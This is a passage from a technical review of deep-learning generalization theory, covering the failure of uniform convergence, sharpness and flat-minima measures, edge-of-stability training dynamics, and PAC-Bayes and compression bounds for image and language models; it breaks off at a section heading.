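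To build the mirror-image dataset, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Because both classes cover their spheres evenly, the new dataset is as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points, and the argument from the linear case applies again.

Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges so far that the nearest point on the other sphere is misclassified, but near a random new point it tends to run between the two spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale, which makes them generalize, and complicated on a very small scale near the training data, which makes uniform convergence fail.

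That conjecture goes well beyond the evidence, since both datasets were designed for the purpose. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. They do establish that a network can generalize well even when no bound of the standard type explains it, so careless proofs need not be the reason the earlier bounds failed.

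### Comparisons across thousands of networks

A vacuous bound might still be a good predictor if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. For their main set, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained every network to the same training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted part of the generalization gap.

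They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares networks in pairs. τ is 1 if the network with the higher value of the measure always has the larger generalization gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is no relationship. Since a measure can score well just by tracking one influential setting, they also computed τ while changing one setting at a time and averaged the results.

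| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings | Depth changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Best sharpness measure shown | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

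The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Much of this came from depth, because deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalization gaps, while each extra layer adds another factor to the product in the bound. Dropout caused a similar reversal, since more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. The spectral bound was still the most informative of the norm-based measures in an information-theoretic test that ignores direction, so it was related to generalization, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory requires.

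Sharpness measures, which describe how much the training loss rises when the weights are disturbed, did best overall. The path norm was the best of the norm-based measures and had the right sign for all seven settings.

Dziugaite and colleagues, whose worst-case test no measure passed, also broke their results down by type of change. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. The result was different on MNIST with a batch size of 1, which shows how much such findings depend on the setup. All measures had trouble predicting the effects of changes in width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were correct in a large share of the cases. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed.

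The path norm's good results have not held up well. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Switching to Adam, another common training method, at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1, and it no longer moved steadily in one direction as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000 again. Test error barely changed throughout. Zhang and Louis also prove that in networks with normalization layers, a suitable training schedule can make the weights arbitrarily large without changing the learned function at any step.

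Some researchers would reply that a good measure should depend on the training method, since the method affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this when predictions change. They object to measures that change by several orders of magnitude while the error stays almost the same.

### Whether a tight bound is possible at all

A better formula may not fix these failures. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound of a broad type is uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

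Suppose a class can shatter d inputs, the data are drawn uniformly from those inputs, and the training set contains at most d/2 examples. At least half of the inputs are then missing from the training set. Suppose also that training returns a network h that fits its examples. The true labels might agree with h everywhere, making its error 0, or the labels of the missing inputs might be set by coin flips, in which case h gets about half of them wrong and its error is about 1/4 or more. A bound computed from h and the training set is the same in both cases, so it must be off by about 1/8 in at least one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such bounds fail in this way for a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

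The argument in "Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found" covers bounds that use the learned weights, so according to the paper it applies to the spectral-norm and path-norm bounds. A natural repair is to let the bound also depend on the training algorithm. For such bounds, the paper proves that an algorithm that is good at learning certain functions cannot also have a bound that is tight for all distributions.

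Their example uses parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of certain input bits are on. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. An algorithm biased toward some of them will return a favored function whenever one fits the data. Its error is 0 if that function is the true one, but 1/2 if the true function is another parity function that agrees with it on the training examples. The algorithm and the data are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them must be off by at least 1/4 in one case. In a version with 11 classes, no estimator comes within 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

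Gastpar and colleagues themselves say it is debatable how much this matters for real networks. The theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for SGD on photographs, because they count arbitrary labelings as possible data, and nobody needs a guarantee for those. In practice, a tight bound has to rest on an explicit assumption about the data or the algorithm, which most published bounds lack. The theorems do not apply to estimates from held-out test data, which use information from outside the training set.

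Later work has tried to supply more specific information. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) presents a bound intended to cover overparameterized networks, and claims an advantage over VC bounds when the dataset is not much larger than the network. Other researchers have returned to algorithmic stability. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes it as probably the only other widely used technique for proving generalization bounds, and it can work where uniform convergence fails.

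Newer versions of stability hold only for a given data distribution, not for every dataset, which is one of the ways to avoid the impossibility theorems. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) builds on this idea with a method that can in principle certify any learning algorithm, although its current implementation handles only gradient-based ones. Litman and Guo, who consider norm and spectral bounds vacuous at practical scale, are also doubtful about stability. The classical stability bounds require a limit on how steeply the loss can change anywhere in weight space, and no such limit is available for the nonconvex losses of deep networks.

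## Flat minima

The sharpness measures that did best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues come from the older idea that a network generalizes when training ends in a flat region of the loss. In 2017, a short proof showed that the usual measures of sharpness can take almost any value while the network's predictions stay the same. Researchers have since worked out how large training steps push a network toward flatter regions, but not why this sometimes lowers test error.

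### Why flatness might help

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions generalize because they take fewer bits to describe. If the loss stays low while a weight is anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, "0.4" is precise enough. If the weight has to be between 0.41370 and 0.41372, specifying it takes five decimal places. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, connect this to minimum description length, the principle that models with shorter descriptions generalize better.

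Flat minima may also generalize better for a geometric reason. If the loss on new data is a slightly distorted copy of the training loss, the distortion does little harm where the surface is flat. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) call this argument intuitively appealing in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. For example, consider a single weight w with training loss ½λ(w − w*)², where a larger λ means a sharper minimum. If the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is 0.1 farther along, the test loss at w* is 0.005 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 100. The argument assumes that the distortion is about equally large at flat and sharp minima.

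### Measures of sharpness

Most definitions use the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Near a minimum θ*, where the gradient is zero, a small change δ in the weights gives

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The common measures are:

- Largest eigenvalue, λmax: the curvature in the steepest direction.
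- Trace, tr(H): the sum of all the curvatures. Random noise with standard deviation ρ on every weight raises the loss by about ½ρ²·tr(H) on average.
- ε-sharpness: the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε of the minimum, divided by 1 + L(θ*). For small ε this is about λmax·ε² / 2(1 + L(θ*)).
- Volume flatness: the volume of the connected region around θ* where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. This is closest to the 1997 definition.

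### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues revived the idea to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Engineers wanted to use large batches because many processors can share the work. The researchers trained six networks with Adam, running each five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of 10% of the training set. They stopped each run when the loss no longer improved. To measure sharpness, they looked for the largest rise in the loss within a small box around each solution. Each weight w could move by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1). They multiplied the rise by 100 and divided it by 1 plus the loss at the solution.

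| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
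| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The large-batch solutions were 9 to about 220 times sharper, although the loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions. Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A gradient computed from 256 examples is a rough estimate, and its errors can push the weights out of a narrow basin but not a wide one.

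Their own results leave doubt about whether sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. The increase in sharpness does not predict the size of that loss across datasets. Sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and by a factor of 33 in the last row, where accuracy fell by 5.3 points. They also tried to improve large-batch training with methods including data augmentation and adversarial training, which reduced the accuracy gap but still produced relatively sharp solutions.

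Other researchers questioned whether large batches themselves caused the generalization gap. With 50,000 images, one pass over the data takes about 195 updates at a batch size of 256 but only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments that traced the gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. It also reports ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate that started low and then rose to a value proportional to the batch size. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) adds that small-batch training had been observed to move the weights farther from their starting point, so small-batch and large-batch solutions differed in more than sharpness.

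### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, criticized measures of sharpness. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. But this rescaling can greatly change the network's sharpness.

The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂·relu(w₁·x). Let the only training example be x = 1 with y = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and its second derivatives are w₂² for w₁, w₁² for w₂, and 2w₁w₂ − 1 for the pair. Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and there the Hessian is

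H = [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for x = 1 | Trace of H | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The two networks give the same output for every x, so they have the same test error on any data. One eigenvalue is zero in both cases, because moving the weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the loss. The largest eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, and a large enough α makes both arbitrarily large.

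Dinh and colleagues prove that the same holds for ReLU networks in general. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large λmax, and in deep networks rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling can also inflate ε-sharpness by shrinking one layer until a step of length ε can set its weights to zero. For example, at (0.001, 1000), subtracting 0.001 from w₁ reduces the output to zero. Volume flatness instead makes all minima equally flat, because the low-loss region extends along the whole curve of equivalent weights and has infinite volume.

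Keskar and colleagues had also measured sharpness within random 100-dimensional subspaces and again found that large-batch solutions were much sharper. Dinh and colleagues could not extend their objection to this measure for ordinary ReLU networks. They also accept that, among the solutions that standard training finds, the ones that generalize tend to be flatter. Their proof shows that two networks with the same predictions can differ in sharpness without limit, so sharpness alone cannot explain generalization. The proof does not rule out a correlation between the two among networks that nobody has rescaled by hand.

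It does not defeat the description-length argument either. After moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), w₂ needs one more decimal place and w₁ needs one fewer, so the total is unchanged. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the contradiction arises because the Bayesian arguments for flat minima use a measure of information that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas flatness does.

### Scale-invariant sharpness

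One reply is to move each weight in proportion to its size. This gives adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its worst-case form is

S(w) = max of L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every i

If the changes are random instead, the average rise in the loss is about (ρ²/2)·Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In the example, the sum is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 0.01·100 + 100·0.01 = 2 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling the weights no longer changes the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this invariance also holds for the layers of modern image networks and, at least approximately, for those of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The scale of the outputs still matters, however. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident and drives its sharpness toward zero without changing its choices.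 Normalizing the outputs as well removes this effect.

Adaptive sharpness had predicted test error well on small datasets, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it in more modern settings. They took 56 vision transformers trained by other researchers on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. This was an easier test than the earlier large comparisons because all the networks had the same architecture and their sharpness was measured on the same images. Even so, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without output normalization.

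They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, on CLIP (a model that links images and text) and on BERT. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which themselves helped or hurt generalization depending on the setup. In several cases, the sharper networks consistently did better on out-of-distribution data. The correlation with training settings would explain why Keskar and colleagues found a clear relationship on their six networks, since they varied only batch size, which affects both sharpness and test error.

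### Sharpness-aware minimization

The other reply was to train for flatness directly and see whether test error falls. In 2021, Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed a method for doing this called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights w, rather than the loss at w itself. Each update takes two gradient computations. The first finds the uphill direction, and the algorithm takes a trial step of length ρ that way. The second finds the gradient at the trial point, which the algorithm uses to update the original weights.

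SAM improves accuracy in practice, and Andriushchenko and colleagues cite this as a reason to take sharpness seriously. They point to results from Chen and colleagues (2022), which suggest that SAM helps vision transformers in particular because these otherwise converge to very sharp minima.

These gains are weaker evidence for the flatness explanation than they seem. The original SAM is not scale-invariant. With ρ = 0.1, the loss it minimizes is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so it can reduce this loss partly by rebalancing layers, which doesn't change the function. An earlier analysis by Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion also found that computing the sharpness on small subsets of the training examples matters. The argument about flat regions of the full training loss doesn't predict this. SAM changes the gradient at every step of training, and its benefit may come from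 an effect of that change other than flatness.

### How step size controls curvature

Research on the training process has given firmer results. On the loss ½λw², gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. The weight shrinks toward the minimum if λ is below 2/η, but above that value each step overshoots by more than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where λmax is at most 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, this limit is 20, so the minimum at (1, 1) is stable. The minimum at (10, 0.1) exceeds the limit, and an output error of 0.1 near it becomes −0.9 after one step and 8.1 after two.

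Rescaling the layers changes both λmax and the optimizer's behavior, because the optimizer takes its steps in the actual weights. The change in λmax is therefore not an objection here.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks train right at this limit. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it uses the whole training set for every step. Simon and colleagues describe λmax as first rising steadily, a phase called progressive sharpening, and then leveling off at or just above 2/η, a phase called the edge of stability. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), reports similar results for residual networks and for text models, including transformers.

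When λmax passes 2/η, the oscillation itself moves the weights toward lower curvature, so training can recover. The simple formula predicts that it will diverge, but real losses are not quadratic. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (10, 0.11) with a step size of 0.025, for which the limit is 80. The output error is 0.1, and each step reverses its sign and makes it about 1.5 times as large. After 14 steps the loss has risen from 0.005 to about 135. By then the oscillation has reduced w₁ to 8.8, and two steps later λmax is below 80 and the error is shrinking. The weights settle near (7.16, 0.14), where λmax is about 51.

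In large networks the correction usually acts before the loss gets so high. Suppose the weights swing around a center w̄ along the steepest direction, and x is the displacement at a given moment. A Taylor expansion of the gradient has a term proportional to x, which averages to zero over the swings, and a term ½x²·∇λmax, which does not. On average, therefore, the weights follow

dw̄/dt = −∇L(w̄) − ½σ²·∇λmax(w̄)

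where σ² is the average of x². This is ordinary gradient descent in very small steps plus a penalty on curvature. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out the stabilizing effect in 2022. Simon and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to several optimizers and found that such penalized equations closely match the whole course of full-batch training on realistic networks.

This supports half of Keskar and colleagues' claim, since experiments confirm that larger learning rates and smaller batches lead to lower curvature. Theory now predicts the effect quantitatively for full-batch training, but comparable equations for training with random batches exist only in more specialized settings. In one of them, where the noise comes from random changes to the labels, training penalizes the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue.

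### From curvature to test error

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed as an open question why this pressure toward low curvature sometimes improves generalization. It doesn't improve generalization in the two-weight network. Training lowered λmax from 100 to 51, but w₁w₂ is 1 at both minima, so the network makes the same predictions as it would have at (10, 0.1).

Low curvature can still limit how steep the function is. If the training label is a instead of 1, the fitted network has slope a for positive inputs, and the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂², which is at least 2a when w₁w₂ = a. Rescaling the weights can make the minimum sharp even when the slope is small, but it can't bring the trace below 2a. Sharpness would therefore not rank networks reliably, even where flatness guarantees a simple function. Andriushchenko and colleagues call a version of this the weak hypothesis,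 under which the flattest networks generalize well but others may too.

Wu and colleagues review settings where theorists have proved such a link. One is matrix sensing, which means recovering a large matrix of low rank r from limited measurements by learning it as a product of two oversized factors. If the matrix has d rows and columns and the measurements are random, a number of measurements proportional to r·d is enough for the solutions with the smallest trace to recover the matrix exactly, with high probability. The same holds for a two-layer network whose units square their inputs.

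Another case is a two-layer ReLU network with one input, trained on noisy data with squared error. Low curvature of the loss at a minimum limits how much the slope of the learned function can change in the interior of the data, but hardly limits it near the edges. Fitting every noisy point requires so many slope changes that the minimum must be sharp, so gradient descent cannot settle there unless its steps are very small. In an experiment with 30 noisy points and 1,000 hidden units, larger steps gave functions with fewer linear pieces. An intermediate step size worked best, since very large steps made the function too simple.

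The link breaks in settings closer to practice:

- Classification loss. With the logistic loss, a two-layer network can fit every noisy label and still sit at an arbitrarily flat point if it is confident enough. The curvature of that loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. At an output of 10, this is about 0.00005.
- Many inputs. In high dimensions, a single unit can pick out one training point at the edge of the data and fit it at little cost in curvature. The guarantees then weaken quickly as the dimension grows, and for some shapes of data they disappear. Weight decay prevents this, as does removing the constant terms from the units.
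- Depth. In a simplified linear network with k layers, which learns each coefficient as a product of k weights, the flattest solutions minimize a weighted sum of |xᵢ| raised to the power 2 − 2/k. For two layers the power is 1, which favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients. For ten layers it is 1.8. With equal weights, the spread-out solution (0.5, 0.5) then costs 0.57 and the sparse solution (1, 0) costs 1, so flatness selects the wrong answer when the truth is sparse. Weight decay has the opposite tendency and favors sparser solutions as depth increases.

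Wu and colleagues note that there is still no theoretical explanation for networks with more than two layers and nonlinear units, which includes nearly every network in use. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, in simple models where the right measure is known, the measure depends heavily on the data, and they say this dependence is poorly understood for realistic data. A general theory would have to specify which kind of curvature matters for which data.

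*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* raises a more basic doubt about any explanation based on where training ends. Stopping early usually makes the generalization gap smaller, and the gap is zero before the first step, when the network is not at a minimum. This is evidence against flat minima as an explanation of the gap, but weaker evidence against the newer work, in which the curvature penalty acts throughout training.

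## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds date from the 1990s, but they gained support after 2015 as the explanations in the last three sections fell out of favor. They guarantee a lower error for a trained network when it takes less information to describe. In 2017 they gave the first known error guarantees below 100% for overparameterized networks, and by 2024 researchers had extended them to a language model with 70 billion parameters. Wilson concludes that deep learning never needed a new theory of generalization. The guarantees are valid, but many apply to an altered version of the network, and they don't explain why training finds networks with such short descriptions.

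### Charging for description length

Uniform convergence over a finite class treats all N classifiers alike. Each gets an equal share, δ/N, of the allowed failure probability δ. The countable-hypothesis bound lets these shares differ. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every classifier h a weight P(h), called its prior, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The proof then takes three steps:

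1. For one fixed classifier and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by more than t to exp(−2nt²).
2. Choose a separate t for each classifier, so that this chance equals P(h)·δ.
3. The chance that any classifier exceeds its own t is at most the sum of all these chances, which is at most δ.

Solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

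L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With equal weights of 1/N, this is the earlier bound for finite classes. With unequal weights, the class can be infinite if its members can be listed. Wilson points out that this covers real networks, since a computer stores each weight with a finite number of bits. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but not false. Gastpar and colleagues showed that a tight bound needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm, and here that assumption enters through the prior P.

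One useful prior comes from file sizes. The theorist fixes a file format before training and gives a network that takes b bits the weight 2^(−b). These weights add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69·b. For 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the arithmetic gives:

| Network | Size in bits | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 1 kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |
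| Compressed to 100 kilobytes | 800,000 | 2.4 |
| Small Inception network, 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19 |

Only the first of these bounds is informative. The bound becomes vacuous once the compressed network takes up about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example. An ordinary network file is hundreds of times larger, so the bound is useful only if the network can be compressed by that much without losing accuracy.

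The random-label argument does not rule out this bound, because the bound's complexity term depends on the trained network. A random label from ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all these labels from the images in effect contains them, so for almost every random labeling its file must be about that large. The bound on the gap is then at least 1.07. True labels have patterns, so a network with a much smaller file may fit them.

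### From one network to a distribution

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct," and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior. The PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single network with a probability distribution Q over networks, which the theorist may choose after seeing the data. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average of L(h) over Q ≤ average of L̂(h) over Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

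The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from the prior P. It is the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes bound is nearly the same as the countable-hypothesis bound. Spreading Q over many networks lowers the divergence.

Suppose a weight has a bell-shaped prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and training sets the weight to 0.4. If the network still works when noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to the weight, Q can have that same standard deviation, and the weight adds 2.6 to the divergence. If the network tolerates only noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, the weight adds 11.1. PAC-Bayes turns the description-length argument for flat minima into a theorem, but the guarantee covers the average error of noisy copies of the network rather than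 the error of the trained network itself.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained six fully connected networks to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, running SGD on 55,000 images until the training error was almost zero. They centered Q on the trained weights and P on the random starting weights. They then used gradient descent to minimize the bound, adjusting the center of Q and the amount of noise on each weight.

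The resulting bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% for a network with 471,000 weights to 22.3% for one with 2.4 million. The measured test error of the noisy networks was about 3%. In the best case, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was a vacuous 135%.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, called this result creative but thought it gave little insight into which properties of a network help it generalize. They proposed a more explicit route. Suppose a trained network f has a simpler stand-in g, with q parameters that can each take r values, and g's outputs stay within γ of f's on every training example. Leaving out constants, the error rate of g is then at most

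(share of training examples that f classifies with margin at most γ) + √(q·ln r / n)

A linear classifier shows how a margin allows compression. Suppose its weight vector and its inputs all have length 1, and its margin is γ. A random procedure replaces each weight cᵢ with γ²/(8cᵢ) with probability 8cᵢ²/γ², and with zero otherwise. On average every weight keeps its value, but only about 8/γ² of them are nonzero. With γ = 0.1 that is about 800, even if the classifier started with a million. On any given input, the new classifier will probably make the same prediction as the old one.

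Deep networks allow something similar because they damp noise. Arora and colleagues added noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the signal's norm, and it faded as it passed through the later layers. Compressing a layer causes errors that behave like this noise, so the later layers largely remove them. The spectral-norm bounds, by contrast, assume that errors grow as much as possible at every layer. Arora and colleagues report bounds orders of magnitude smaller than the earlier ones.

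*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined PAC-Bayes with standard tools for compressing networks. Its bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, barely better than the 99.9% error rate of guessing among 1,000 classes. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it were compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size the method achieved. In that case, the countable-hypothesis formula gives a bound of about 36%.

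### Tighter bounds on images

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much further by training networks in a compressed form from the start. They write the full list of D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights and P is here a fixed random matrix, not the prior. Training adjusts only w, which has far fewer than D entries. The method then rounds each entry of w to one of a few learned values and stores the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. For MNIST, the best compressed network took up 0.38 kilobytes, about as much as 380 characters of plain text.

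| Dataset | Error from guessing | Best earlier bound, prior fixed in advance | New bound, prior fixed in advance | New bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

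The bounds in the last column are much tighter than those in the column before it, but they explain much less. To get them, researchers split the training set in two, train a network on the first part, center the prior on that network, and compute the bound on the second part. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the second part. But nearly all the learning happens while the prior is being built, and the bound does not limit the complexity of what the network learns there. Lotfi and colleagues found that the divergence from such a prior is close to zero, which leaves little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out data. This certifies that the network has a low error but does not explain why. For CIFAR-10, the relevant figure for explaining generalization is therefore 58.2%, not 16.6%.

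The bounds with a fixed prior also respond to changes in the data as a theory of generalization should. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network got a better bound than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 parameters. When Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the pixels, which destroys the local structure that convolutions use, the fully connected network got the better bound. When they shuffled the labels, every error bound was 100%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, because describing the new solution as a change to the old one took few bits.

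### Language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. This loss has no upper limit, but the bounds above need one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solved this by smoothing the predictions so that no probability gets too close to zero. It used a new compression method, SubLoRA, to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, covering models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds.

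Those bounds required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. They also counted each document as one example, since tokens within a document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. It uses martingales, a tool from probability theory for sequences in which each step depends on earlier ones. Because a training set has many more tokens than documents, n increases greatly and milder compression is enough. The method gives non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which is used in practice and writes good text.

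*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies why larger language models generalize better. It considers models that split a computing budget most efficiently between model size and training data, which keeps the number of parameters per token constant. The description length per token is therefore proportional to the number of bits per parameter, so adding parameters and data together does not by itself improve the bound. The bound improves with scale because larger models tolerate coarser rounding of their weights and because their loss varies less from token to token. From this, Finzi and colleagues derive a scaling law in which the generalization gap shrinks predictably as models grow.

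### Wilson's argument

In a 2025 position paper, Wilson uses these results to argue that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias, which combines a very flexible class of models with a preference for simple solutions, without ruling out complex ones. The textbook remedy for overfitting is instead to restrict the class of models.

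His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each higher power. If a simple curve fits the data, the polynomial uses mostly low powers, and if the data are pure noise, it fits the noise. He also tested a penalized polynomial of degree 15 on training sets of 10 to 100 points from functions of varying complexity. At every size, it did at least as well as an unpenalized polynomial of the same degree and a polynomial of degree 2. Like the networks in the random-label experiment, the penalized polynomial can fit random labels and still predict well when the data have a pattern, and nobody considers it mysterious.

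Wilson measures a trained neural network's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the bound needs only an upper limit, and the size of the stored file provides one. Wilson offers compressed size as the precise measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had found missing. Wilson also extends the argument to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

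Wilson is right that a theory immune to the random-label argument already existed. But the theorem is informative only if trained networks are highly compressible, and in 2016 nobody had shown that they were compressible enough. He says that non-vacuous bounds for large networks without added noise appeared only later, and gives the 2022 paper as an example. He also cites its 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 to show how tight the bounds can be. He does not mention that this figure depends on a prior trained on part of the data, although he coauthored the paper that argued against using such figures as explanations.

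### Why trained networks are compressible

A compression bound shows that a network with a short description and a low training error will also have a low test error. In the terms of the first section, it is a guarantee rather than a mechanism, because it applies regardless of how the network was found. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim the reverse, so a network might generalize well without being compressible.

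Wilson replies that large networks are inherently biased toward compressible solutions. He argues that as a network grows, flat and simple solutions take up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data, so almost any search will find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a good fit, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. He also cites work showing that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. But he says why larger models have a stronger bias toward simplicity is an open question.

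The evidence on network size is also more mixed than he suggests. He lists the 2022 paper among those whose bounds can become tighter as networks grow, but according to its limitations section, the image bounds are tighter for smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to generalize better. His claim has clearer support in language models.

### Which network the bound covers

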